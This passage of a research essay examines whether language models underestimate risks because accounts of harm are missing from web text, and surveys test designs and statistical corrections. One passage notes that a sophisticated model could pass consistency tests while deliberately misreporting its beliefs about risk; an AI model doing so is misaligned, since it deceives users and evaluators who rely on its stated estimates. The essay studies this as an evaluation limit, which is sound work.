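The second model takes its risk estimates entirely from the corpus and then nearly doubles the odds of every harm, as a cautious assistant might. Only the other two rows show how it differs from the first model. The test therefore needs actions that text describes accurately and actions that it makes look too dangerous, as well as actions that it makes look too safe.

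About a hundred actions would probably be enough. If the corpus errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the model errors scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95% interval for the slope would extend about 0.16 on either side of the estimate.

### Noise can create a false slope

Both errors are calculated from the same estimate of the true rate. If a trial happens to record fewer harms than usual, the corpus and the model will therefore both seem to exaggerate the danger, even if they are unrelated. Across many actions, this chance variation creates a spurious slope between the two errors.

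Let V be the variance of the real corpus errors and U the variance of the chance error in the log-odds of the true rate. With enough actions, the fitted slope approaches

(bV + U) / (V + U).

The researchers will find a slope of U/(V + U) if b is really 0, and a slope of 1 if b is really 1. Noise therefore raises the measured slope when b is between 0 and 1, which makes the model look more like a copy of its corpus than it is.

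The size of the problem depends mostly on the number of harms in the record. If k out of n people come to harm, U is about 1/k + 1/(n − k). In the clinic's review of supervised fasts, two of 768 stays led to hospitalization, so U is about 0.5. If every action had a record like that and V were 1, a model with a true slope of 0 would appear to have a slope of 0.33. With 50 recorded harms per action, the false slope would be only about 0.02. This makes rare and fatal harms the hardest to test, although they matter most.

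Researchers could also use two independent records of each rate, one to calculate the corpus error and the other to calculate the model error. The chance errors would no longer be correlated, and the fitted slope would be too low instead of too high. If the real slope is between 0 and 1, the two methods would give a lower and an upper limit for it, apart from ordinary sampling error.

Even an accurate slope doesn't prove that the accounts caused the model's errors. People who think fasting is safe may write cheerful diaries and also state outright that it is. A model could learn to underestimate the danger from those statements rather than from the diaries.

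### Lee's design for clinical trials

The published proposal most similar to this test is in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, by Sungmin Lee, who has not carried it out. Lee would take 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, give several models only what was known at the start, such as the drug, the disease and the design, and ask them to estimate each trial's chance of success. Lee expects the models to overestimate the chances of trials that failed.

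Looking only at failed trials would make almost any forecaster seem optimistic. Suppose 40% of the trials succeed and nothing in the descriptions shows which. A sensible forecaster gives every trial a 40% chance, including the failures. To detect optimism, researchers would have to compare the average forecast for all the trials with the 40% that succeeded.

Lee also suggests comparing fields of medicine. For each field, researchers would measure the share of published results that are positive and the real share of successes in trial registries, then check whether models make larger errors in fields with more publication bias. This test has the same weakness as the similar regression above, because researchers would use the real success rate to calculate both the publication bias and the models' errors. Lee thinks a positive correlation between the two would show that publication bias directly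 causes the errors, but noise in the success rates could also produce one.

In a second proposed experiment, models would make the same forecasts with different records in the prompt: none, related successes, related failures, both, or both plus an analysis of why each failure happened. Lee predicts that successes alone will make the forecasts worse. The experiment would be cheap to run, but it would show how models use selected records in a prompt, not what they learn from such records in training.

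### Remembered results

Fezzi's study of 675 cancer trials resembles the first of these experiments, except that the models forecast whether a trial would finish rather than whether the treatment worked. It shows how easily such a test can measure the wrong thing. Fezzi's main score is the AUC, the probability that a forecaster gives a randomly chosen completed trial a higher chance of finishing than a randomly chosen stopped one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

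The descriptions revealed whether a trial had stopped early, because they included the number of patients who actually enrolled, which is lower when a trial stops early. The median was 296 patients for completed trials and 96 for stopped ones. Dividing actual by planned enrolment predicted which trials had stopped with an AUC of 0.755, without using a language model, while planned enrolment alone was no better than guessing. Researchers studying harm should therefore use the description from before the trial began, which the registry keeps.

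The models could also identify many of the trials. When Fezzi removed the titles, registry numbers and enrolment figures, Claude Opus 5.5 still produced the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did so for 43%. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial was useless, because all four answered yes for at least 89% of them. Claude also identified 66% of the trials with results posted since the start of 2025, so choosing trials with recent results didn't help much.

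Fezzi tested the models on 136 trials whose outcomes they were less likely to have seen, because the registry first listed these trials as finished or stopped only after GPT-5.5's training data ended. GPT-5.5's AUC fell from 0.844 to 0.647 and Claude's from 0.899 to 0.722. Claude's training data ended later, so it could have seen the outcomes of 93 of these trials. But its lead in AUC over GPT-5.5 was only 0.01 on those 93, compared with 0.24 on the 43 whose outcomes neither model could have seen. Memory of the outcomes therefore doesn't seem to explain Claude's advantage, though only nine of the 43 trials had stopped early. The new trials may also have been harder to predict, so memory may not explain the whole drop in AUC.

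A model can legitimately recall a published rate for a risky action, but a low slope on well-known rates wouldn't show how well it estimates risks that have no published rate. Researchers could fit one slope to rates published long before the model's training data ended and another to rates first published afterwards. If the first slope were near 0 and the second near 1, the model would be recalling rates rather than correcting for missing accounts.

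Unfamiliar harm rates are hard to predict even for specialised programs. *A novel language model for predicting serious adverse event results* (2025) used 22,107 trials to develop a system that predicts serious harms from a trial's registration. Its AUC for picking the group with more harm was 0.776, and its typical error on the rate in the control group was 18.6 percentage points. Large errors by a chatbot on such trials would therefore be weak evidence of bias unless most of them were in the same direction.

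### What a model's number stands for

In *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, Wagner and Abend (2025) use a biased coin to separate three things people might want from a model: how text about the coin is likely to continue, how often the coin lands heads, and the best guess for the next toss. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the best guess for every toss is heads.

Yes-or-no questions about harm have the same problem as the success-or-failure labels for clinical trials, so the test should ask for a rate.

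Wagner and Abend point out that the probabilities a base model gives to the endings of a diary match real events only if the training text reports events faithfully, which it usually doesn't. These probabilities can still be used to check whether the model has learned how the diaries end. If it hasn't, a slope near 0 might only mean that the model learned little from the accounts. Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues found that the probabilities in a model's completions don't reflect its explicit answers (*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models*, 2024), so researchers should measure both.

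The wording of a question and the order of its options can also affect a model's answer. Lovering et al. (2025), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated*, found that GPT-4o-mini often chose the first of two options in a prompt regardless of how likely each was, while Llama 3.1 8B chose the second. Researchers should therefore vary the wording and the order, and ask how many people will be fine as well as how many will be harmed. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a sensible routine in which the prompt contains the evidence and the event but no decision or reward, and researchers ask five times in separate conversations and average the answers.

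Refusals are harder to handle. In Cho and Koshiyama's test, between 2% and 30% of a model's answers were exactly 50, which they treated as a kind of refusal and left out. For risky actions, leaving out refusals could bias the result, because a cautious assistant may refuse mostly when the danger is greatest, so its remaining answers would also be a selected sample. Researchers should report the refusals for each action and check whether the slope changes when they treat refusals differently.

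Training an assistant to be cautious could also hide what its base model learned, so the laboratory should test both. Suppose the base model has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0. If the assistant has the same slope and an intercept of 0.6, post-training has made it more cautious about every action without correcting the pattern of errors across actions. If the slope falls to 0.2, post-training has corrected most of that pattern.

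### Do stated risks govern choices?

A model might state one level of risk when asked but act as if the risk were higher or lower. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this on four medical diagnosis tasks, using GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model estimated the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, decided whether to diagnose it.

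If the stated probability contained everything the model had used, learning the model's decision wouldn't help predict the true diagnosis. The decision did help in all 16 combinations of model and task. Adding it reduced prediction error by only about 5% or 6% on average for the stronger models, compared with 15% for Llama. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine combinations and clearly didn't in one.

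These tests can't detect consistent understatement of risk, the error that matters most here. A model that stated half of every risk it estimated, but based its decisions on the full estimate, would pass both tests because halving keeps the risks in the same order and loses no information. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated model could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

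Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used a method that could detect whether a model states only half the risk it acts on. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments) and asked 16 questions about each case. Some questions set a threshold for acting. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability was above 10%, told to treat a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that wins nine points or loses one. All three imply a threshold of 10%. A model that halved its stated risk would start acting when that stated risk was well below the threshold.

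The strongest of three models examined closely, GPT-5.6 Terra, acted close to the thresholds it was given. Weaker models often demanded a higher probability when the question was a bet. For the best models, a single stated probability captured more than 90% of what all the other answers revealed about the model's behaviour, but it captured much less for weak models. The models with public training text are mostly smaller than the leading ones, so their stated risks may be less reliable.

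Smolin and Wilder also had two models reason about a case several times before answering. About half the variation in a model's stated probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning it produced. A laboratory therefore needs several answers for each action, each with new reasoning.

Insurance questions could provide a simple check on a model's estimates of harm. Suppose medical cover for a ten-day fast costs $100 and pays $1,000 if the person needs hospital treatment. On average, the cover is worth buying only if the risk is above 10%. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* builds its insurance questions this way, dividing a fixed price by the chosen threshold to get the payout. If a model states a 5% risk but recommends the cover, its stated figure may be too low. The model may also be risk-averse, as many people who buy insurance are. Asking the same model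 about neutral events, such as a lost parcel, would help separate the two explanations.

### Training matched models

A laboratory could test whether missing accounts cause a model's optimism by training copies of one model on text that differs only in which accounts are missing. Suppose researchers collect thousands of accounts of 40 activities and know how every episode ended. They train the first copy on all the accounts. For the second, they remove three quarters of the accounts of harm at random, which gives a selection ratio of 0.25. For the third, they remove the same number of accounts of harm, starting with the least popular.

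If the second copy gave lower estimates of harm than the first, the missing accounts would be the cause. If the second and third copies also gave different estimates, that would show that it matters which accounts of harm survive, perhaps because the popular ones are more dramatic. Researchers could find out whether selecting for popularity removes more accounts of harm than harmless ones by counting how many of each are removed, without training a model.

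The copies have to match in every other way. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered dangerous biology out of training text, shows how to do this. Its filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text, 550 billion tokens, and in one version the researchers replaced removed documents with acceptable ones to keep the share of scientific text similar. In the fasting experiment, the replacements could be texts about fasting that describe no outcome. They should also be as long as the accounts they replace, because length had its own effects in Xing and colleagues' experiment on popular posts.

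The researchers would then ask about activities that appeared in the accounts and about others that didn't. If the second copy also underestimated the danger of the unseen activities, it would have learned in general that risks turn out well. Using invented activities would ensure that the answers didn't come from remembered statistics. But nothing in the text would show that accounts of an invented activity were missing, so even an ideal reasoner would repeat the rate in the text. To make the test fair, the training text could include the complete results for half of the activities. A model could then learn from that half how much the accounts leave out and apply a similar correction to the other half.

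Earlier experiments suggest that models can learn a rate from scattered episodes. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the results of individual coin flips, without any document stating a coin's bias, and then asked about the coins. The researchers could tell from a model's answers whether it had trained on a 70% coin or an 80% coin in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all eight for GPT-4, although the models' absolute accuracy was not high. A laboratory could cheaply repeat this with most of the tails deleted and see whether a model ever learns to allow for the missing results.

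The accounts could be machine-written. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that a Llama model rated many documents as obviously machine-written, but that training on them still changed its beliefs. Real diaries might have a stronger or weaker effect.

Cost is the main obstacle. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that developers often can't afford to retrain a model for every mixture of data they want to compare. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) offer a cheaper method. They take a saved copy of a model from partway through training, edit the relevant documents in the next batch of text, and repeat only that part of the training. In one study, they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned certain jobs and measured the effect on the model's gender bias. They found that current methods of identifying relevant documents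 don't fully explain what a model learns. So if researchers deleted accounts of harm and saw no effect, they might have missed other documents that mattered.

A difference between copies would also mean little unless it was larger than chance alone would produce. The laboratory should therefore train several copies on each version of the text, shuffling the documents differently each time.

Finally, the laboratory would have to give all the copies the same post-training and test them again. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) did this with models trained on different amounts of text about AI, comparing them both as base models and as assistants. For risky actions, this comparison would show whether an error caused by missing accounts persists in the assistant people use.

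### Results that would count against the claim

The claim depends on accounts of risky actions reporting harm less often than it happens. If they reported harm accurately, a slope of 1 would show only that the model had copied the corpus.

If the accounts leave out harm, the strongest evidence against the claim would be a slope close to 0 for rates that the model couldn't have memorized, with a 95% interval such as −0.1 to 0.2. The matched models would also have to give the same estimates whether or not their training data included the deleted accounts. Matching estimates would be convincing only if the models' predictions of how diaries end differed, since otherwise the deletions might have been too small to affect the models.

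An assistant could also lack an error that its base model has. Suppose the base model had a slope of 0.8, but the assistant's estimates were no lower than the real rates, even for actions that the corpus makes look too safe. The claim would then be true of the base model but not of the assistant that people use.

A slope of about 0.5 would support a weaker form of the claim. If the intercept were 0 and the training text made the odds of a harm look like a quarter of their true value, the model would treat them as half their true value.

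## Can the bias be corrected?

An analyst who knew how likely each episode was to appear in the training data could correct the estimated rate of harm with simple arithmetic. Economists and statisticians have several methods for doing this, but all of them require some information about the episodes nobody wrote about. A developer without that information may do better to add different data or let the model look up the real rate.

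### Weighting each account

Suppose a certain kind of person has a 2% chance of answering a survey. Each answer from such a person then stands for 50 people, so a statistician can count it 50 times. This method, inverse-probability weighting, gives every account a weight of 1/π, where π is the chance that an episode of that kind reaches the sample. The estimate is

rate of harm = sum of 1/π over the harmful accounts ÷ sum of 1/π over all accounts.

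In the earlier example of 1,000 fasts, 10% of the harmed people posted, and 30% of their posts became popular enough to enter the corpus. A harmful fast therefore had a 3% chance of entering the corpus. A harmless fast had a 2% chance, because 40% of the unharmed people posted and 5% of their posts became popular enough.

| Outcome | Fasts | Chance of reaching the corpus | Accounts in the corpus | Weight | Weighted total |
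|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 3% | 3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Harmless | 900 | 2% | 18 | 50 | 900 |

The rate of harm in the corpus is 14.3% without weights and 10%, the correct rate, with them. Only the ratio of the two selection chances matters, so dividing the odds of harm in the corpus by that ratio, 1.5, gives the same answer.

The method assumes the analyst knows these chances. The next table shows what happens if the analyst has to guess how many harmed people post but gets everything else right.

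| Assumed share of harmed people who post | Weight of each harmful account | Estimated rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.7 | 18.2% |
| 10% (correct) | 33.3 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 16.7 | 5.3% |
| 40% | 8.3 | 2.7% |

An analyst who guesses 20% would have done slightly better to leave the posts alone, since 14.3% is closer to the truth than 5.3%.

Large weights also magnify the effect of chance on the estimate. With two harmful accounts instead of three, the estimate would be 6.9%, and with four it would be 12.9%. About one in twenty corpora like this would contain no harmful accounts, and the estimate would be zero.

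If no harmed person posts, weighting cannot recover the rate of harm. Their chance of selection, π, is then zero, so the weight 1/π is undefined, and there are no accounts to weight. Fatal accidents come close to this case when accounts come only from the people who took the risk.

### Heckman's two equations

The economist James Heckman faced a similar problem with wages. Economists can see what a woman earns only if she has a job, and women who would earn little may be less likely to take one. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that became a well-known journal article in 1979, describes such a sample with two equations. One is for the outcome and the other is for whether anyone gets to see it:

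outcome: Y = Xβ + U

selection: S = Zγ + V, with Y visible only if S is above zero.

For a diet, Y could be the weight someone loses and X the things that affect it, such as starting weight. S is the person's inclination to post, and Z is whatever affects that inclination, such as how many followers they have. β and γ measure how strong these effects are. U and V are everything else that affects Y and S, respectively. If people who do unexpectedly well are also unexpectedly keen to post, U and V are correlated, and the posted results overstate how much weight dieters typically lose.

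Heckman assumes that U and V follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve). The average result among people who post is then

Xβ + ρσλ,

where ρ is the correlation between U and V, and σ is the standard deviation of U. The last term, λ, depends on how likely the person was to post. If V is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, then λ = φ(Zγ)/Φ(Zγ), where Φ(Zγ) is the chance of posting and φ(Zγ) is the height of the bell curve at that point. It is close to zero for people who were almost certain to post and grows as the chance falls.

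Suppose dieters lose 7 kg on average, σ is 6 kg and ρ is 0.5. If half of them post, λ is about 0.80 and those who post lose 9.4 kg on average. If only 5% post, λ is about 2.06 and those who post lose 13.2 kg on average.

To correct the bias, the analyst first estimates each person's chance of posting and uses it to calculate λ, then fits the outcome equation to the posted results with λ as an extra variable. Including λ accounts for the effect of selection, so the estimate of β is usable. Economists have adapted the approach to yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a fast ended in hospital.

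The bell curve is a strong assumption. The method relies on it less if something affects whether people post but not their results, as follower numbers might. Such a variable can also reveal the bias. In Heckman's example, having children affects whether a woman works, so it can seem to lower wages among working women even if it has no effect on pay. Similarly, if dieters with few followers appeared to lose more weight than dieters with many, we might suspect that people with few followers post only when their results are spectacular.

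Selection doesn't always distort estimates much. Heckman applied the method to women aged 30 to 44 in a 1967 survey and found that selection affected estimates of how many hours they worked, but he found little sign that it affected estimates of their hourly wage.

The first step is the obstacle for web text because it requires data on people who didn't post. Heckman calls a sample "censored" if it can be used to estimate the chance of selection, and "truncated" if it can't. The wage survey was censored because it included women without jobs, while a collection of fasting diaries is truncated because it includes only people who posted. Heckman notes that this difference doesn't matter if the chance of selection is known from another source, but nobody seems to know how likely a fast is to be written about.

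### Working out the chances from repeat attempts

Researchers who study publication bias have found a way to estimate selection from the selected results themselves. Andrews and Kasy (2019), in *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias*, start from the z-statistic, a study's estimated effect divided by its standard error. By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If p(z) is the chance that a result of z gets into print, and ω is the true effect on the same scale, then the published results follow

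f(z | ω) = p(z) × φ(z − ω) ÷ average of p(z) given ω.

When journals publish selectively, the distribution of published results is the usual bell curve around the true effect, multiplied at each point by the chance that such a result is published, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. To correct a published result, the analyst finds the true effect for which that result would be the median of all published results. Suppose a journal publishes every significant result and a tenth of the others. The correction then lowers a published z of 2.0 to about 0.7 and hardly changes a z of 5.

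As with the weights, p(z) must be above zero everywhere, and only its relative size matters. The basic version also assumes that publication depends on the result and not separately on the true effect. The correction can't repair a badly designed study.

Andrews and Kasy estimate p(z) in two ways. The first uses replications, in which other researchers repeat a published experiment and report the result whatever it is. Without selective publication, pairs in which only the original is significant should be as common as pairs in which only the replication is, provided that the two studies are the same size. Any imbalance shows how much more often significant results are published. The second method uses only the published studies and compares precise ones with imprecise ones, assuming that the two kinds don't study systematically different effects.

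For 18 economics experiments, the first method implied that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to appear as insignificant ones, and the second gave a similar figure. This is a selection ratio of about 0.03, close to the one for poor results on the Atkins diet. Part of this difference arose because the replicators chose the most important significant finding in each paper. Correction raised the number of results whose 95% intervals included zero from two to 12.

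Selection can also favour unremarkable results over striking ones. In an earlier draft of their paper, Andrews and Kasy (2017) found that deworming studies seemed more likely to enter a research review if they showed no significant effect on children's weight, although the estimate was too rough to rule out the possibility that there was no selection.

The replication method could be adapted to risky actions, though nobody seems to have tried. Researchers would find people who had posted about a fast, then record how their next fast went, even if they didn't post about it. In the example of 1,000 fasts, 10 harmed people and 360 unharmed people post. Suppose they all fast again at the same 10% risk. Nine of the 10 people harmed the first time would be fine the second time, and 36 of the 360 who were unharmed would come to harm. Dividing 9 by 36 gives the posting ratio, 0.25.

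The calculation works even if some people are more prone to harm than others, but it assumes that a first fast doesn't change the risk of the second. It also assumes that everyone tries again, but people who ended up in hospital during their first fast are unlikely to, and those who died can't.

### Separating what happened from what people mention

Machine-learning researchers have built a similar correction into the model itself. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that identifies what is in a photograph but was trained only on captions. Captions, like books, rarely mention that bananas are yellow, so an ordinary program learns that yellow is absent from photographs of bananas.

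Their program makes two predictions for each word. One is the probability v that the thing is present in the image. The other is the probability r that a person would mention it, given that it is present or absent. Let y = 1 mean that the caption mentions the thing, and z = 1 mean that the thing is there. For an image I, the chance of a mention is

h(y = 1 | I) = r(y = 1 | z = 1, I) × v(z = 1 | I) + r(y = 1 | z = 0, I) × v(z = 0 | I).

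Training compares only h with the captions, so the program can predict that an image contains yellow but that people wouldn't mention it. The researchers began with the assumption that people mention exactly what is present, then let training adjust it, so that the two parts would take on their separate roles.

Misra and colleagues trained programs on about 80,000 images and tested them on other images, using full lists of which of 73 kinds of object each image contained. On a standard measure of precision, an ordinary program scored 63.7 and one with the correction scored 66.8. A program trained on the full lists scored 76.3, so the correction closed about a quarter of the gap. On photographs from Flickr, the correction raised precision from 5.7 to 11.2, but the researchers could check those results only against users' tags. The program had therefore become better at predicting what people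 tag, but may not have become better at recognizing what is in the photographs.

Nearly all of the improvement disappeared when the researchers made r the same for every image, so the correction depended on the image. A text model reading about fasting has no equivalent. At best, a diary that mentions a drip and three missed days of work might let it infer an unstated hospital stay. That could correct for harm left out of an account, but not for the experiences of people who never wrote one.

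Recommender systems, which suggest films or songs, have a problem closer to that of missing accounts. People mostly rate what they chose to watch or hear, so the average rating is too high. To correct for this, developers can weight each rating by 1 divided by the chance that this user would rate this item. They can estimate that chance because they know which pairs of users and items have no rating. They can also ask some users to rate items picked at random, as Yahoo did for a set of song ratings it released to researchers. Language model developers can't similarly pick a thousand fasts at random and have people write about them.

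### Why a web corpus is harder to reweight

Web pages aren't labelled by outcome, so a developer would have to find every account of a risky action among billions of documents and classify how it ended. Language models could do much of this, but even a low error rate would matter. In the fasting example, wrongly marking 1% of the 360 harmless posts as harmful would add nearly four false cases to the ten real ones.

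The selection chances are mostly unknown too, but a developer can measure the part it controls. It could label a sample of accounts before and after its own quality filter to see whether the filter removed more of the accounts that describe harm. It could then correct the filter ratio, but not the posting ratio or any effect of votes on which posts it was able to collect.

Even if the weights are right, they apply to whole pages, and one page can contain many claims. For example, a blog post by someone who fainted on day six of a fast might also claim that fasting cures diabetes. If the developer counts the post 33 times because it reports harm, the model also trains on the diabetes claim 33 times. It might also memorise the post's wording instead of learning anything about risk. A developer could apply the weight only to the sentences that describe the outcome, but nobody seems to have published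 a test of this.

Research on colours suggests that better source data can reduce bias more than a clever correction can. Zhang and colleagues counted the colours of objects in labelled photographs and in Wikipedia. The counts from photographs had an average correlation of 0.64 with people's judgements, compared with 0.33 for those from Wikipedia. Penguins were most often blue in Wikipedia because the blue penguin is a species with its own article. Larger models did no better on the team's tests. Models trained on images as well as text did better but still showed some reporting bias.

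### Adding registries and safety reports

For risk, the nearest equivalent to a labelled photograph is a record of everyone who took part. A count of attempts can help even without their outcomes. Andrews and Kasy make this point about preregistration, in which researchers announce an experiment before running it. A register shows that some experiments went unpublished, but not what they found, which in Heckman's terms turns a truncated sample into a censored one.

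If no harmed person posts, the number harmed can in principle be found by subtraction. The corpus contains 18 harmless accounts, each with a weight of 50, which implies 900 harmless fasts. If a register shows that 1,000 people fasted, the other 100 must have come to harm. In practice, the estimate would be far too rough with so few posts. The number of harmless accounts would typically vary by about four either way, which would shift the estimate by about 200 people. Measuring the harm this way would take many thousands of fasts, and people who fast at home don't register.

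A registry that records outcomes makes the calculation unnecessary. Developers could add clinical trial results, injury figures from sports bodies and reviews like the one of 768 supervised fasts. Safety reports would help only if they came with the number of trips, because a collection of accidents, like the medical papers on the Superman challenge, leaves out the people who weren't hurt.

We don't know how well models would learn from such records. *Cross-Care* found no sign that models had learned the disease rates in a public American survey, so adding one more table to a corpus of trillions of tokens may do little. Developers could restate the figures in many documents of different kinds. Researchers have used this method to give models false beliefs, and it should work at least as well for true ones. But repeating the figures would also spread any mistake in them. If a developer wrote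 a thousand documents that gave the clinic's rate as the risk of fasting at home, the model could become confident in the wrong figure.

### Adding failed experiments

Chemists have tested whether failures make useful training data. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) used a small language model that predicts the product of a chemical reaction written as text. It had learned from about 396,000 reactions in American patents, nearly all of them successful.

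They then trained it further on one family of reactions in two ways. The first was ordinary fine-tuning on successful reactions only. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a separate program learned to tell successes from failures and rewarded the model for predictions that looked like successes. The table shows how often the model predicted the right product for successful reactions it hadn't seen.

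| Successes in the training data | Failures in the training data | Fine-tuning on successes only | Reinforcement learning on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 748 | 54.9% | 58.6% |
| 220 | 748 | 68.5% | 63.2% |

Failures helped when successes were scarce, but the simpler method did better when there were ten times as many successes. The researchers also created the failures in this test artificially, by moving an atom to the wrong place in the product.

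A second test used real laboratory screening data and counted a yield under 1% as a failure. Reinforcement learning helped a little even when the model had all the successes, raising accuracy from 87.7% to 89.1%. When the model had only a tenth of them, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the validation set from 61.0% to 64.4%. On the test set, where an answer counted as correct if any of the model's ten best guesses was right, accuracy rose from 42.7% to 44.1%.

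*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites this research as early support for the idea that published failures would correct a model's positive bias. The support is weak because Toniato and colleagues measured whether a model predicts the right product when a reaction works, not whether it accurately estimates how often reactions fail. A chemist could get better predictions from their model and still be too hopeful about the next experiment. Web text about fasting also has the opposite shortage, with many reports of success and few of harm.

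Records of failed experiments are hard to get. According to IBM Research's *How to make AI models more accurate*, the company's own account of the same research, chemists already accept that failures are valuable but have few places to publish them. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a finding that about two thirds of the null results in one set of social science experiments were never written up. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* recommends electronic lab notebooks, which store every experiment in a standard format as the chemist does it. This directly addresses the bias in what people choose to post, because nobody has to decide afterwards whether a failure is worth reporting. A fasting app that logged each fast from the first day would do something similar, if its users kept logging after things went wrong.

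Some failures are also more informative than others. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* proposes separating experiments that failed because of poor methods, sound experiments that found nothing, and experiments where nobody can tell which happened. It warns that publishing many unsorted failure reports could be worse than the current lack of them. Reports of harm need similar sorting. Most of the clinic's patients with severe high blood pressure already had high blood pressure when they arrived, but a model trained only on the phrase "severe high blood pressure during a fast" would attribute it to the fast.

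### Looking up the rate

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and have a search tool add the real rate to the prompt when someone asks about a risk. Models use the supplied rate well, since every assistant in Cho and Koshiyama's control test repeated the rate it was given. This is probably the cheapest remedy, and it can use figures published after training ended.

The success of a search tool depends on which pages it returns. Search engines rank pages partly by how many others link to them, so popularity can bias the results too. If the tool returns five cheerful diaries, the model may lower its estimate of the danger, much as Qwen3-8B's predictions followed the number of deaths among the five patients in its prompt. Medical abstracts can also mislead models, which tend to accept favourable wording unless told to check for it.

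A tool can copy errors even from a good source. The review of supervised fasts misprints the hospital percentage, and a tool that copied it would understate the risk more than a hundredfold. Retrieving the counts and having the model calculate the percentage from them would avoid this.

The rate also has to fit the person asking. The clinic's rate, for example, is a poor guide for someone who takes insulin. If the search finds no suitable rate, the assistant needs to say so, because otherwise it will rely on what it learned from the diaries.

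### Training on known outcomes

Post-training could reward a model for estimates that match what happened. The developer describes a case, the model gives a probability of harm q, and the developer compares it with the outcome y, which is 1 if harm followed and 0 if it didn't. With a reward of −(q − y)², the average reward over many similar cases is

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p),

where p is the rate of harm in those cases. The best answer is q = p, so this training rewards the model for matching the rate in the cases rather than the rate in its text.

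The cases must therefore be a fair sample, or the same bias comes back. If a developer takes its outcomes from forum posts, p is the rate in those posts. Clinical trials with posted results are a better source, but they leave out trials whose results weren't posted.

The squared reward also barely penalizes underestimates of rare harms. A model that estimates a 10% risk at 1% loses an average of 0.0081. A model that estimates a 1% risk at 0.1% is also too low by a factor of ten, but it loses only 0.000081, a hundred times less. A logarithmic reward reduces this difference to about ten times. It equals log q if harm occurs and log(1 − q) if it doesn't, where q is the model's estimated probability of harm. Developers could reduce the difference further by training on rates from large groups instead of single outcomes.

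No published experiment seems to have trained a model in this way on the harms of risky choices. The model might learn only the rates of harm for the activities it was trained on. Further training did little to change the deepest biases in Olmo 3's opinions, which had come from its main training text, so a general tendency to expect good outcomes could also be hard to correct. The developer could check whether the correction extends to other activities by training on half of a set of activities and testing on the rest.

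### Could a correction make models too alarming?

A developer who adds stories of harm to the training text can easily add too many. After the posting stage in the fasting example, there are 10 harmful posts and 360 harmless ones. Adding 30 typical accounts of harm would bring the rate in the text to the correct 10%. Adding 100 would bring it to 23%. To know when to stop, the developer needs the true rate, which it could then give to the model directly.

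The danger is greater if the developer applies the same correction to every activity. Suppose it finds that text about fasting makes the odds of harm look a quarter of their real size, and trains its model to multiply the odds of every harm by four. The estimate for fasting rises from 2.7% to the correct 10%. But for an activity whose real rate of 10% had been reported accurately, the model would now estimate 31%. In the paragliding example, news articles already made death look a hundred times too likely, and the correction would make it look nearly four hundred times too likely. A general instruction to be more pessimistic has the same weakness, because it also applies to risks the model already estimates correctly.

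Exaggerating danger can hurt people. Someone who hears exaggerated warnings about the side effects of an antidepressant may stop taking a drug that works. People may also start to ignore an assistant that warns them about everything, even when they ask about something dangerous.

These are reasons to correct the model's estimate of each risk towards that risk's measured rate, and to add accounts of safe attempts where the training text has too few. After each change, a developer could check the signed errors separately for dangers that the text understates and those it overstates. Otherwise, better estimates for fasting could hide worse ones for paragliding deaths.
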